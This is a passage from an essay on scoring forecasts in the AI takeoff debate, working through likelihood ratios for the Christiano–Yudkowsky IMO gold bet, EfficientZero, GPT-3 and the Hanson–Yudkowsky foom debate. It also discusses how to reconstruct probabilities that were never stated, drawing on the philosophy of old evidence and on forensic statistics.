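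In 2025, problem 6 was combinatorics, so the rule selects it, and neither OpenAI's model nor Google's solved it. Christiano's 4% event did not happen in either year. This is why *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the bet's outcome not very clear-cut. The main question had a clear answer, but Christiano was right about the kind of problem he most doubted an AI could solve.

Yudkowsky can't earn any bits for the hardest problem because he never gave a probability for it. Christiano had offered him more credit if he bet on it.

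The missing number also makes the main award less certain. "An AI won gold" describes what happened less precisely than "an AI won gold without solving the hardest problem". Assume for simplicity that any AI able to solve the hardest problem would also have won gold. Christiano's 8% for gold then splits into 4% with the hardest problem solved and 4% without. The award for the more precise event depends on how Yudkowsky would have split his 16%.

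| Yudkowsky's chance of the hardest problem (hypothetical) | His chance of gold without it | Award to Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12% | 1.58 bits |
| 8% | 8% | 1 bit |
| 12% | 4% | 0 bits |

Christiano guessed that Yudkowsky's expectations were more spread out than his own. If so, Yudkowsky probably gave an AI solving the hardest problem at least half the probability he gave one winning gold, and the finer award is at most one bit. If Yudkowsky thought that an AI good enough for gold would most likely solve every problem, the award could be close to zero.

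The simplifying assumption is open to doubt. One commenter thought an AI was more likely to solve the problem chosen by Christiano's rule than to win gold, because the rule might select a problem that a standard program can handle. He pointed to problem 3 of the 2005 exam, which software could have proved in one line. Another commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, thought gold would be much easier. He wrote that a program with specialized methods might score 35 points on the 2015 exam without coming close to solving problem 6, a combinatorics problem. An AI scored 35 points in 2025, also without solving problem 6, which was again combinatorics, but it was a general language model, not a specialized program.

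### Recovering likelihoods from an announced update

Yudkowsky earned his bit for his forecast. Awarding points to his view of takeoff would require the probability of gold under each view, which neither man stated. But Christiano did say in advance how gold would change his beliefs, and you can infer the missing likelihoods from that.

He wrote that gold might move him from a 30% chance of "hard takeoff", another name for fast takeoff, to 50%. His prior odds were therefore 30 to 70 and his posterior odds 50 to 50. Dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds gives a likelihood ratio of

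(50/50) / (30/70) ≈ 2.33

or 1.22 bits. This step needs only the two beliefs. To find the likelihoods themselves, you also need his overall probability of gold, which was 8%. Bayes' theorem, rearranged, gives

P(gold | fast) = P(fast | gold) × P(gold) / P(fast) = 0.50 × 0.08 / 0.30 ≈ 13%

P(gold | slow) = P(slow | gold) × P(gold) / P(slow) = 0.50 × 0.08 / 0.70 ≈ 6%

You can check the result by averaging. Weighting 13.3% by 0.30 and 5.7% by 0.70 gives back his 8%.

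If no AI had won gold, his probability of a fast takeoff should have fallen. The chance of no gold was 86.7% on the fast view and 92% overall, so his new probability should have been 0.30 × 0.867 / 0.92, or about 28%. He did not mention this fall, but he was committed to it, because if one outcome would raise a belief, the other must lower it. The two possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, must cancel. Here, an 8% chance of gaining 20 points balances a 92% chance of losing 1.7 points.

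Christiano also said that gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The same calculation applies to this update.

| | Fast takeoff | Transformative AI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before | 30% | 25% |
| Announced belief after gold | 50% | 40% |
| Implied likelihood ratio | 2.33 (1.22 bits) | 2.00 (1 bit) |
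| Implied chance of gold if true | 13.3% | 12.8% |
| Implied chance of gold if false | 5.7% | 6.4% |
| Implied belief if no gold | 28.3% | 23.7% |

The decimals are more precise than Christiano's beliefs, since he introduced these figures with "maybe" and "something like that". If he would have moved to 45% or 55% on fast takeoff instead of 50%, the ratio would be 1.9 or 2.9. Still, the method gives a usable estimate for a worldview that had no stated likelihood, and the estimate comes from someone who takes both views seriously. His figures also imply a 13% chance of gold on the fast view, close to Yudkowsky's 16%.

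The ratio of 2.33 is probably too high for what happened. Christiano wrote that if an AI won gold in only some of the four years, without being able to solve the hardest problems, his update would be "somewhat more limited but in the same direction". An AI did win gold this way, but he did not say how much smaller his update would be. If gold of this kind moved him only to 40%, the ratio would be 1.56, or 0.64 bits. If he also thought gold with and without the hardest problem were equally likely, his 50% for gold in general would be the average of 40% without it and 60% with it.

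Christiano's list of what the bet did not test is another reason for caution. He wrote that it had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded areas, because theorem proving had attracted little investment. It did not test his habit of extrapolating trends, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. It also did not test whether economically important areas will see heavy investment before takeoff, because theorem proving has little economic importance. These ideas are some of the main supports for the slow view. His argument that somebody will build a slightly worse version of any powerful machine first is strongest where many people are trying to build one.

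He did think a gold medal would suggest that takeoff is limited by "sociological facts and engineering effort" rather than by the gradual improvement of models as they grow. If a neglected ability can go from very weak to world-class within four years once capable teams take it up, other abilities might too. The argument is reasonable, but it seems like weak support for a ratio above 2, given everything he said the bet did not address.

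By 2025, olympiad mathematics was no longer neglected. OpenAI, Google and a smaller company called Harmonic were all working on it, and their progress looked fairly gradual from the outside. An AI missed gold by one point in 2024, and two scored exactly the minimum for gold in 2025. *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that Google's model was realizing potential that already existed. It cites the results of models released before the contest when tested on the same exam. The best of these models solved a problem of medium difficulty and got significant partial credit on two easier ones when given four tries per problem.

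The exam was also relatively easy. According to a comment by Greg Burnham in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, more than 15% of human contestants solved problem 3, a higher share than for any problem 3 in the previous ten years. Christiano had expected that if an AI did win gold, the most likely reason would be an easy exam in one of its four attempts. An exam's difficulty has nothing to do with takeoff, so gold on an easy exam is probably weaker evidence for the fast view than gold on a hard one.

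Other details favor Yudkowsky. OpenAI's Noam Brown, whom Willison quotes, said the result surprised even many researchers at the company. He also said it came from new general-purpose techniques, whereas earlier AI successes in games had usually taken years of work on a single domain. A new method that suddenly opens up an ability is the kind of event Yudkowsky had said he cared about. Christiano had written before the 2025 exam that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years was near the 90th percentile of what he expected. That is faster than he thought likely, but it is roughly a one-in-ten event, which is not rare.

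Readers of *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, a LessWrong thread, disagreed about whether the result was surprising. One called it "not an update for anyone paying attention", and another replied that the Manifold market had stood at around 40% just before. Both were judging the result against expectations in July 2025, whereas the bit is calculated from probabilities stated in early 2022. If Yudkowsky and Christiano would both have given gold the same probability by June 2025, then the July results favored neither of them, and any evidence for Yudkowsky came from progress over the preceding three years.

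### How much of the bit belongs to the worldview

Christiano's post originally advised onlookers who gave the two men equal weight to give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano if an AI won gold, and otherwise to give Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky. A commenter objected that this was far too strong, since neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. The commenter proposed factors of 1.05 and 1.005 instead, and favored a larger update for a gold in 2022 than for one in 2025.

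Christiano replied that his factors were right for a literal mixture of experts, which averages several people's forecasts and reweights the people by Bayes' theorem as results come in. They are also right if the two men stake their credibility on a prediction market. Another commenter gave an example in which each man starts with 1,000 units of play money. At odds of 9 to 1, Christiano stakes 333 and Yudkowsky stakes 37. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky has 1,333 and Christiano has 667, a factor of 2. If none does, Christiano leads by 1,037 to 963, a factor of 1.08. Changing the odds to match a 12% chance, halfway between the two forecasts, raises Yudkowsky's stake to 45 and Christiano's factor to 1.10.

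But Christiano granted that real observers might reasonably update less. What people know about the two men from other sources is not independent of this bet. The bet also compared their estimates after a few hours of thought, while observers want to know whose model of AI is right. Neither man had a particularly careful view of the question, so it would be reasonable not to update very much. Christiano moved the advice to a footnote and agreed that it was unreasonable as a prescription.

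The commenter and Christiano were both right, about different things. The factor of 2 is the correct score for the two forecasts as stated. How much of it carries over to the worldviews depends on how much of the gap between 8% and 16% came from them. Suppose only a quarter did, and the rest came from different memories of olympiad problems, different amounts of time spent on exam papers, and Yudkowsky's having reacted to a forecast that seemed too low. Keeping the midpoint at 12% and shrinking the gap from eight percentage points to two, the worldviews alone would have given 13% and 11%. Gold then yields

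log2(13/11) ≈ 0.24 bits

in favor of Yudkowsky's view, a factor of about 1.18. The quarter is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the true share. On the same reckoning, the commenter's factor of 1.05 amounts to attributing about 7% of the gap to the worldviews.

Comments from others in the discussion give some reason to think the share was small. One person said he would take Yudkowsky's side of the bet, probably for different reasons, and believed most people working in deep learning would go even higher than 16%. Another gave 30%, on the intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought. The gold result put this second forecaster 1.9 bits ahead of Christiano and 0.9 ahead of Yudkowsky, without any claim about takeoff. Someone certain of a slow takeoff could also have given 30% if they knew enough about where theorem proving was heading.

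The result bears more directly on Yudkowsky's belief that the future is hard to predict. In the 2021 thread, he had complained that skeptics keep saying, until about two years before an achievement arrives, that it won't come in the next five or ten years. Christiano thought people understood the future well enough to have "the right to be surprised" by an AI gold, and wrote that being wrong about this would be evidence that his error bars were too narrow in general. An AI won gold less than four years after he had put the chance below 4%. One result can't show that he is overconfident, because events with a 4% or 8% chance do sometimes happen. Even if he is, it doesn't follow that takeoff will be fast, because someone with wider error bars should give more probability to surprises in both directions, including a takeoff slower than Christiano expects.

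### Timelines and takeoff in one bundle

Some people took the gold medal as a win for fast takeoff because they thought the two camps also disagreed about timelines, meaning how soon powerful AI will arrive. One commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* recalled that people had confused long timelines with smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both. By the time the result came in, the commenter had lost track of which underlying models had produced the disagreement.

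Timelines and takeoff speed are separate questions. Powerful AI could arrive soon, after a few years of visible and economically important progress, or decades from now in a single jump. An AI that wins gold earlier than expected is direct evidence that AI is advancing quickly. If someone thinks short timelines and fast takeoff tend to go together, the same evidence will raise their probability of a fast takeoff, even if it has no bearing on takeoff speed once you know the timeline.

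Christiano's figures show how large this effect can be. Suppose "short timelines" means transformative AI by 2040, to which he gave 25%, and the chance of gold depends only on timelines. In the earlier calculation, that chance was 12.8% if timelines are short and 6.4% if they are long. He did not say how strongly he linked timelines with takeoff, so suppose also that half of his 30% for fast takeoff came from worlds with short timelines. Gold then changes his beliefs as follows.

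| World | Before | After gold |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, fast takeoff | 15% | 24% |
| Short timelines, slow takeoff | 10% | 16% |
| Long timelines, fast takeoff | 15% | 12% |
| Long timelines, slow takeoff | 60% | 48% |

The total probability of fast takeoff rises from 30% to 36%, a likelihood ratio of 1.31, or 0.39 bits. The odds of fast against slow takeoff stay at 3 to 2 if timelines are short and 1 to 4 if they are long, so somebody who already knew the timeline would learn nothing about takeoff from the medal. The whole rise comes from gold making short timelines more likely, since fast takeoff is more probable under short timelines in this set of beliefs. A person who saw no connection between timelines and takeoff speed would stay at 30%.

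This indirect route could raise Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff to at most 44%, short of the 50% he announced. Its effect is largest if every world with short timelines has a fast takeoff. In that case, 25 of his 30 points for fast takeoff come from short timelines and rise to 40, while the other 5 come from long timelines and fall to 4. If his numbers are exact, he must also have counted at least a little direct evidence about takeoff, which would have to come from his point about engineering effort. But he offered all these numbers as rough guesses, and the difference between 44% and 50% is too small to show that he had more than timelines in mind.

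## Reconstructing a probability that was never stated

For the olympiad bet, both men gave a probability in advance, and Christiano also said how a gold medal would change his mind. For most events that people cite in the takeoff debate, nobody did either. To award Bayes points for one of these events, somebody who already knows what happened has to estimate the probability each view would have implied beforehand.

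Yudkowsky and Christiano tried this in November 2021 with a system called EfficientZero. Christiano eventually gave a rough probability but Yudkowsky did not, so the likelihood ratio is missing one of its two probabilities.

### What EfficientZero did

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which learns Atari video games from very little practice. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, here points in the game. Such programs usually need a huge amount of practice. DeepMind's early program DQN played each game for the equivalent of about 925 hours. The Atari 100k benchmark allows only 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, or about two hours per game, the same practice time the human testers had.

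On this benchmark, random play scores 0% and the human tester scores 100%. EfficientZero averaged 194% across the games, with a median of 109%. The previous record holder, SPR, averaged 70%, with a median of 42%. EfficientZero beat the human in 14 of the 26 games. Without Breakout, where it scored 414 points against the human's 30.5, its average falls to about 145%, so the median is a more reliable summary.

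EfficientZero is a modified version of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to predict how a game will respond to its moves and then searches ahead through those predictions. Ye and colleagues made three changes. The most important was to compare each predicted game state with the one that actually followed. A state consists of at least several hundred numbers, so the program can learn far more from each comparison than from a single reward. The other two changes were to predict the total reward over several moves, instead of the exact moment of each reward, and to correct for old experience from an outdated strategy. The average score fell from 194% to 88% when the comparison was removed, and to just under 150% when either of the other changes was removed. SPR had already used a very similar comparison, but without MuZero's search.

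### How big the jump was

Yudkowsky wrote that the result, if true, struck him as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". He considered MuZero the central model for anyone trying to build general AI and believed DeepMind had put substantial effort into it. An outside team had apparently beaten it by a wide margin.

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who took part in the conversation, noted that EfficientZero's scores were about 2.7 times the previous record. Yudkowsky thought this figure meant very little. He wanted to measure EfficientZero's lead by sample efficiency, meaning how much more practice the older system would need to catch up.

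Nobody had trained MuZero, the older system, for long enough to find out how much practice it would need to match EfficientZero. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who follows AI research closely, estimated this from a graph in the paper. MuZero appeared to reach about 50% of human level with the same practice that took EfficientZero to 190%. If scores rise in proportion to practice, MuZero would need 190/50, or 3.8, times as much. This is the source of the "roughly fourfold" gain that both men went on to discuss.

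The estimate could easily be too high or too low. The paper's table gives MuZero an average of 56%, which makes the gain 3.5 by the same method, and comparing EfficientZero with SPR makes it 2.8. Using medians, the gain is 4.8 over MuZero and 2.6 over SPR. But learning usually slows as scores rise, so an older system would probably need more practice than it would if scores rose in proportion to practice, and it might never catch up. Christiano guessed that the true gain was more than fourfold.

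### Christiano's half of the ratio

Christiano did not think the result falsified his view, even if the gain was fourfold. He guessed that MuZero had been a twofold improvement on the best system of the year before, which had perhaps been a fourfold improvement on its own predecessor. After those gains, he did not find another fourfold improvement "mindblowing". He also pointed out that the record on this benchmark had been held by SPR, which came from a much smaller academic group, and not by MuZero. EfficientZero looked to him like SPR's better predictions combined with MuZero's search. He thought any academic in the field would have expected that to work, but few of them wanted to reimplement MuZero.

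His probability for a jump depends on how fast earlier progress was, how many people were working on the problem, and how directly they were aiming at this measure. It falls steadily as the field gets more crowded, but never reaches zero. If DeepMind had tried at least as hard as the new team to learn these games quickly, and had failed, he would have given a new project of similar size perhaps a 10–20% chance of making big progress. If DeepMind had tried much harder, he would have been more surprised by such progress. If it had not really tried, he would have been significantly less surprised, but he gave no figure.

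So his number depends on a fact that nobody in the conversation knew. Richard Ngo, another participant, asked why DeepMind had put so much work into other Atari projects if it found Atari uninteresting. Christiano replied that learning a game in two hours was a different problem, and he thought there was about a 50% chance that DeepMind did not care about that problem. Beth Barnes, an AI researcher, said the main change seemed "super obvious" and that people had been discussing it around 2018, so she was confused that DeepMind hadn't tried it. Shah speculated that the change might have made the program worse at board games.

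Yudkowsky thought that this explanation, even if true, conceded too much. If a neglected corner of research can produce a big jump now, the research that leads to transformative AI might come from a neglected corner too. Christiano agreed that his view depends on this not happening. He expects any line of research that gets close to transformative AI to attract far more work than language models did in 2021. A big practical application that came from a clever idea in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. If the Atari paper had turned out to be crucial for making robots work, he said, he would be "actually for real surprised rather than 10% surprised".

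Yudkowsky also objected that if EfficientZero hardly counts because Atari makes no money, most of the smooth graphs that people cite for Christiano's view should hardly count either, since those benchmarks made no money. The arithmetic supports him, because if both views give a jump the same probability, neither view gains Bayes points whether or not the jump happens. Christiano therefore can't count smooth progress on a benchmark as evidence for his view if he would dismiss a jump on the same benchmark as irrelevant.

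### Filling in Yudkowsky's half

Yudkowsky said that his view "permits" such jumps, which could mean almost any probability. Christiano complained that nobody can win many Bayes points against him by citing isolated events to which he already gives a probability of, say, 10%. To win more, Yudkowsky would have to explain how he gives those events a higher probability without losing too many points in the other 90% of cases, when nothing exciting happens.

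Trying several probabilities for the rival shows how much this matters. This example uses 15% for Christiano, the middle of his range, and assumes one jump followed by four comparable results with no jump. If the rival said 30%, the jump multiplies the rival's odds by 30/15 = 2. Each result with no jump then multiplies those odds by 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82, and all four together multiply them by about 0.46.

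| Rival's probability of a jump | Ratio after one jump | Ratio after four quiet results as well |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 2 | 0.92 |
| 60% | 4 | 0.20 |

The rival who said 60% gains the most from the jump but loses that lead after two quiet results. By the fourth, Christiano is ahead by a factor of five. Since one result in five was a jump, the best possible constant forecast was 20%, and its likelihood is only 5% higher than that of Christiano's 15%. Christiano made nearly this point when he said that EfficientZero was definitely evidence for Yudkowsky if Yudkowsky's expectations were just a bit more spread out than his own.

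A single jump can also provide only limited evidence against Christiano's view. If he gave an event a 15% probability, the likelihood ratio in a rival's favor can be at most 6.7, because the rival can't give it more than 100%. To reach that ratio, the rival would have to be certain of a jump, and the first result without one would then refute him completely. An event can strictly falsify a view only if the view gave it zero probability, so the jump would not strictly falsify Christiano's.

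A later result on Atari 100k shows how hard it is to decide what counts as quiet. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) presented a program called BBF that performed about as well as EfficientZero in at most a quarter of the running time. Someone who follows the record score would call this quiet. But BBF is model-free, meaning it does not learn to predict the game and plan ahead. Compared with earlier model-free programs, it was a bigger jump than EfficientZero, reaching human level with a fifth of the practice that the best of them needed.

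EfficientZero V2 later took the record, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) combined five copies of BBF and raised its score, averaged over the middle half of the results, from 84% to 96% of human level. This modest gain took about eight times as much computation.

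Suppose you add just BBF and this 2026 result to the original jump. If both count as quiet, the rival who said 60% ends up slightly behind Christiano, with a ratio of 0.89. If BBF counts as a jump, the same rival is ahead by 7.5. One person's choice of how to classify one paper makes more difference than the whole award for EfficientZero. (The choice of which papers to include is a separate problem.)

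### GPT-3 and the choice of description

BBF can look like an unremarkable result or a jump, depending on what you measure. The same thing happened on a larger scale with GPT-3, where people disagreed about whether it was a jump at all.

Researchers often measure language models by perplexity, which is a log score in another form. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits the model loses per word when it predicts a text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely words, so a lower perplexity is better. One commenter in the 2021 discussion argued that GPT-3's perplexity was roughly on trend, perhaps two years early because OpenAI had spent so much on the model.

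Gwern replied that GPT-3's perplexity on a standard test had nothing to do with its impact. People were struck by what they could do with it, such as getting it to perform a new task by putting instructions or a few examples in the prompt. He challenged readers to name anyone who had predicted in 2018 which abilities would appear at which model sizes. Another commenter compared this to a graph of revenue, which would stay at zero for years and then rise sharply once a model was good enough to sell. Yudkowsky agreed with Gwern and compared perplexity to brain size in human evolution, where no one could have used even a perfectly smooth trend to predict the date of the first moon landing.

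Either side can gain Bayes points from GPT-3 if it can choose how to describe the result. Suppose, for illustration, that the slow view gave 80% to perplexity staying close to trend and the fast view gave it 60%. Perplexity did stay close to trend, so the likelihood ratio favors the slow view by a factor of 1.33. Suppose also that the slow view gave 10% to a sudden jump in what users could do, and the fast view gave it 20%. If the result is described as that jump, the likelihood ratio favors the fast view by a factor of 2.

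We can solve this by using the more detailed description and scoring both facts together. If the two facts are independent under each view, their combined probability is 8% under the slow view and 12% under the fast view, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of the fast view. But the two sides disagree about independence, since Christiano thinks smooth curves are a good guide to what models can do and Yudkowsky does not. To score GPT-3 properly, we would need to know how likely each of them thought the new abilities were, given the curve, and neither said.

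Christiano proposed a sensible way to avoid this in future. If Yudkowsky thinks people will always be able to find some smooth line afterward, then people should name many plausible lines now. The gradualist should give each line a higher probability of staying smooth than Yudkowsky does, and the two can compare the results later.

The quarrel over AlphaGo had even less evidence to draw on, since neither man had given a probability in advance. Yudkowsky remembered superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, giving it a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A reader found that forecasts on two public sites were at about 65% just before the match. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only the superforecasters. The distinction is fair, but a forecast made a few weeks before the match, after AlphaGo had already beaten a professional, is weak evidence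 of what either view of takeoff implied years earlier. People who argue about its successor, AlphaGo Zero, also have to judge from old texts how surprising it was.

### Three ways to get an implied probability

When a view's proponents never stated a probability, you can estimate one from the past record, a model, or the different theories that make up the view.

The historical record seems the most objective source for a probability. AI Impacts searched the history of technology for discontinuities, measuring each by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrived at once. It found ten clear jumps of more than a century, including the first nuclear weapons, and 53 others that were smaller or less clear-cut. Big jumps do happen, but the counts are harder to turn into a probability because AI Impacts looked partly at technologies that people had suggested as likely examples. Even a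 perfect count would give only an average for technology in general, and the two camps disagree about whether advanced AI will be typical.

A narrower record can give a very different number. On Christiano's own rough figures, sample efficiency improved fourfold in one of the two years before EfficientZero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives (1 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 50%. This is far above Christiano's 10–20%, but the two numbers don't contradict each other, because his was the probability of a team beating a well-funded lab that had been trying to do the same thing. Someone who cites EfficientZero as a fourfold gain should compare it with the record of fourfold gains, and by that standard it was hardly surprising.

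Other people's forecasts support the same conclusion. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that within five years a program with 20 minutes of practice would beat human novices at half of all Atari games. EfficientZero had two hours of practice, and it isn't clear whether it would have beaten novices after 20 minutes, but it appeared at about the time researchers had expected something like it. One reader who had written a paper on trends in sample efficiency said the result was somewhat better than he would have expected that year, but not extremely far off the trend.

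Another way to reconstruct a probability is to calculate it from an explicit model of progress. In a simple model of the slow view, suppose that sample efficiency typically doubles in a year, and that the number of doublings follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. A fourfold gain is two doublings, so the chance of a gain at least that large is 16%. If the fast view has the same typical gain but a standard deviation of two doublings, the chance is 31%. These numbers are close to Christiano's 15% and the hypothetical rival's 30%, and a gain of at least fourfold would give the fast view nearly one Bayes point.

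But the model also gives probabilities for gains of a particular size, and these change the answer.

| Size of the gain | Likelihood ratio, fast view to slow view |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.50 |
| 3 times | 0.57 |
| 4 times | 0.73 |
| 5 times | 0.96 |
| 10 times | 3.8 |

If you know that the gain was exactly fourfold, rather than at least fourfold, the evidence favors the slow view. The fast view gets much of its 31% from gains of tenfold or more, which did not occur. In this model, the gain must be slightly more than fivefold to favor the fast view, and nobody measured EfficientZero's gain precisely enough to know whether it was that large.

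The curves are invented, and a bell curve even allows for years when the record gets worse. But any model in which the views differ mainly in spread will have a similar crossover point.

The third method averages over a view's versions, weighting each by its probability. Suppose the version of the fast view with frequent leaps assigns a 40% probability to a jump like EfficientZero, and the version with a quiet run-up assigns it 10%. If the two versions are equally probable, the fast view as a whole assigns the jump 25%, for a likelihood ratio of 1.67 against Christiano's 15%. All of that gain comes from the first version, since the second has a ratio of 0.67 and does worse than Christiano's view. Yudkowsky's own story, in which little changes until a sharp end, sounds more like the second version, so he might have lost points on EfficientZero.

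None of these methods is reliable alone. A past record depends on which cases you count, a model depends on its curves, and an average depends on its weights. If two methods give similar ratios, you can have some confidence in the Bayes points awarded. For EfficientZero, the methods give ratios that favor different sides.

### When each probability is a range

An honest reconstruction will often produce a range for each side. Suppose the fast view seems to imply a probability between 10% and 40% for an event, and the slow view between 5% and 20%. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio of the fast view to the slow view could be anywhere from 10/20 = 0.5 to 40/5 = 8, so the fast view receives between −1 and 3 bits. The event may therefore favor the slow view, even though the fast view's range is twice as high at both ends.

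The direction of the update is certain only if the two forecasters' probability ranges don't overlap. Christiano's range for EfficientZero was 10–20%, assuming DeepMind had tried, so Yudkowsky would have needed to state a probability above 20% to be sure of a gain. If "permits" means anything from 10% to 60%, the likelihood ratio lies between 0.5 and 6.

The extremes may be too pessimistic, because they combine the lowest number for one side with the highest for the other. Often both sides are uncertain for the same reason. Suppose both ranges come entirely from not knowing how hard the task is. If it is easy, the probability is 40% on the fast view and 20% on the slow view. If it is hard, the probabilities are 10% and 5%. The ratio is 2 either way, so this is another case in which people can know a ratio without knowing either probability. It helps to check which uncertainties the two sides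 share before reporting a range of ratios.

If you only need a number for your own use, you can average the probabilities on each side and then divide. If every value in each range is equally likely, the averages are 25% and 12.5%, and the ratio is 2. Averaging the possible ratios instead would give too much weight to cases where the slow view's probability is tiny.

### Evidence that everyone already knows

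Even with a good method, reconstructing a probability after the event is odd. Once you know that EfficientZero exists, your probability that it exists is 100%, whichever view of takeoff is right. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the event can't favor either view.

The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this problem of old evidence in his 1980 book *Theory and Evidence*. Scientists often support a new theory with facts that everyone already knows. Newton, for example, used Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which were decades old by then, to argue for universal gravitation. His argument was plainly good, but a Bayesian already certain of Kepler's laws could not have raised her confidence in Newton's theory because of them.

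Colin Howson, another philosopher, replied that the relevant probability is the one you would have had if you had not known the fact. People reconstructing a Bayes point estimate this all the time, usually without noticing. It is hard to decide what else to forget. For example, if you imagine not knowing about EfficientZero, you have to decide whether you still know that SPR's predictions and MuZero's search work well together. Christiano thought a researcher would have guessed that they do, but he wasn't sure that Yudkowsky would trust his judgment in hindsight. A better estimate could come from researchers who had not yet seen the paper, or from forecasts that people wrote down earlier, like those in the 2016 survey.

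Daniel Garber replied instead that scientists in such cases learn that the theory implies the old fact, and this discovery can be new even when the fact is not. This fits the EfficientZero conversation rather well. Yudkowsky already knew about the result when he brought it up, but he learned from Christiano that the slow view allows for jumps in uncrowded fields, and roughly how often. That should have made him less confident that EfficientZero counted against Christiano. An onlooker might suspect that the view was gaining exactly the exceptions it needed, but Christiano had an independent reason for this one, which is that people work harder on problems that are worth more money.

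### Likelihood ratios from experts

Forensic scientists argue about a similar problem. Many report evidence such as a fingerprint or a glass fragment as a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the match is if the suspect was the source than if someone else was. Some ratios come from large databases, while others rest partly on an expert's judgment.

In 2017, Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argued that Bayesian theory does not justify handing an expert's likelihood ratio to a jury. A juror applying Bayes' theorem combines her own prior with her own likelihoods, and the theorem does not require her to adopt the expert's ratio, which reflects the expert's assumptions. They proposed that experts instead set out a range of reasonable assumptions, from weak to strong, and show how much the ratio changes across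 that range.

Other forensic statisticians disagreed. Franco Taroni and colleagues had already argued that a probability expresses a person's uncertainty, so putting a range around it makes no sense. In a 2018 response to Lund and Iyer, Simone Gittelson and colleagues defended using expert ratios as guidance for a court, which can question the expert and need not accept the number.

Both sides have a point, depending on who is using the ratio. Someone deciding what to believe about takeoff needs a single number in the end, as Taroni argued. But a person who announces on a forum that Yudkowsky has earned two Bayes points is in the position of the expert witness, and readers can't check the award without knowing the assumptions behind it. Forensic scientists can at least test their methods on samples whose source they know, but nobody can test views of takeoff that way.

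Lund and Iyer's proposal is easy to apply to EfficientZero. Each row below uses a different assumption about what Christiano's view implied, and each column uses a different assumption about what Yudkowsky's implied.

| Assumption | Christiano's probability | Ratio if Yudkowsky said 30% | Ratio if Yudkowsky said 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind had tried equally hard | 15% | 2 | 4 |
| DeepMind had not tried (30% is a guess) | 30% | 1 | 2 |
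| The benchmark's own short record | 50% | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The award ranges from two bits in Yudkowsky's favor to about 0.7 bits in Christiano's. The table probably exaggerates the spread, since Yudkowsky would also have raised his probability if he had known that DeepMind had not tried, or that fourfold gains were common. If he had doubled it whenever Christiano doubled his, the ratio would have stayed the same. Finding out how hard DeepMind had worked on the benchmark would narrow the range most, and some of its employees could answer that question.

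## Turning old prose into predictions: the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Christiano gave at least a rough probability for EfficientZero, but Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson gave probabilities for hardly any of their claims in their older debate. They argued on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in 2013.

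"Foom" was their word for a sudden, local takeoff. Yudkowsky thought a single AI would probably improve itself, within weeks or hours, until it was far smarter than anything else. Hanson also expected AI to make the economy grow very fast, but he thought many AIs and their owners would improve together, so no single project would leave the rest behind.

Yudkowsky later said that he had done better than Hanson. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a LessWrong user went back to the text of the debate to check. The reviewer used one document of about 700 pages, to avoid selecting only flattering or embarrassing quotations, and looked for claims on which strong evidence had since appeared. The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better, but that a reader who weighted the topics differently could call it a tie or a large win for Hanson.

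### Surprise as a test

Without likelihoods to calculate a ratio, the reviewer imagined one person who had believed Hanson and another who had believed Yudkowsky, and asked which of them would have been more surprised by later events.

Comparing how surprised a believer in each view would be tells you which side a likelihood ratio favors. If you measure surprise as the log score with its sign reversed, the number of Bayes points awarded is the difference between the two believers' surprise. If the believer in Hanson's view is more surprised, the points go to Yudkowsky.

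But the test doesn't measure how large the award is. It gives the same verdict whether the two believers gave an event 60% and 50%, which makes the award 0.26 bits, or 90% and 1%, which makes it 6.5 bits. The reviewer did hint at some sizes. For example, the reviewer gave Yudkowsky only a small update on whether AI would arrive before computer emulations of human brains, because both men had been very unsure about dates. Hints like this are enough to rank the awards roughly, but not to add them up.

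Even which view the evidence favors depends on who is judging. In a comment on Jotto999's post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), Zack M. Davis thought the exercise too subjective to count as a forecasting record. He wrote that if neither view specifically predicted an event, explaining why your own view was "less surprised" by it is not much harder than rationalizing the view in the first place.

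### Cyc

Cyc is a database of facts about the world that Douglas Lenat and his company have been entering by hand for decades. It has about 25 million entries, such as "Bob works as an engineer", and a program draws conclusions from them. Yudkowsky called nearly all of it "bogus". He suggested replacing every English name in an AI with a random string to see what it could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play exactly as before, but he thought Cyc would prove to contain almost no knowledge of the real world.

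Hanson wrote that other designs might well work better than Cyc's, but if knowing a lot was anywhere near as important as Lenat thought, "I'd expect serious AI attempts to import Cyc's knowledge". Modern AI systems don't need to import it, and the reviewer decided this prediction in Yudkowsky's favor without much hesitation.
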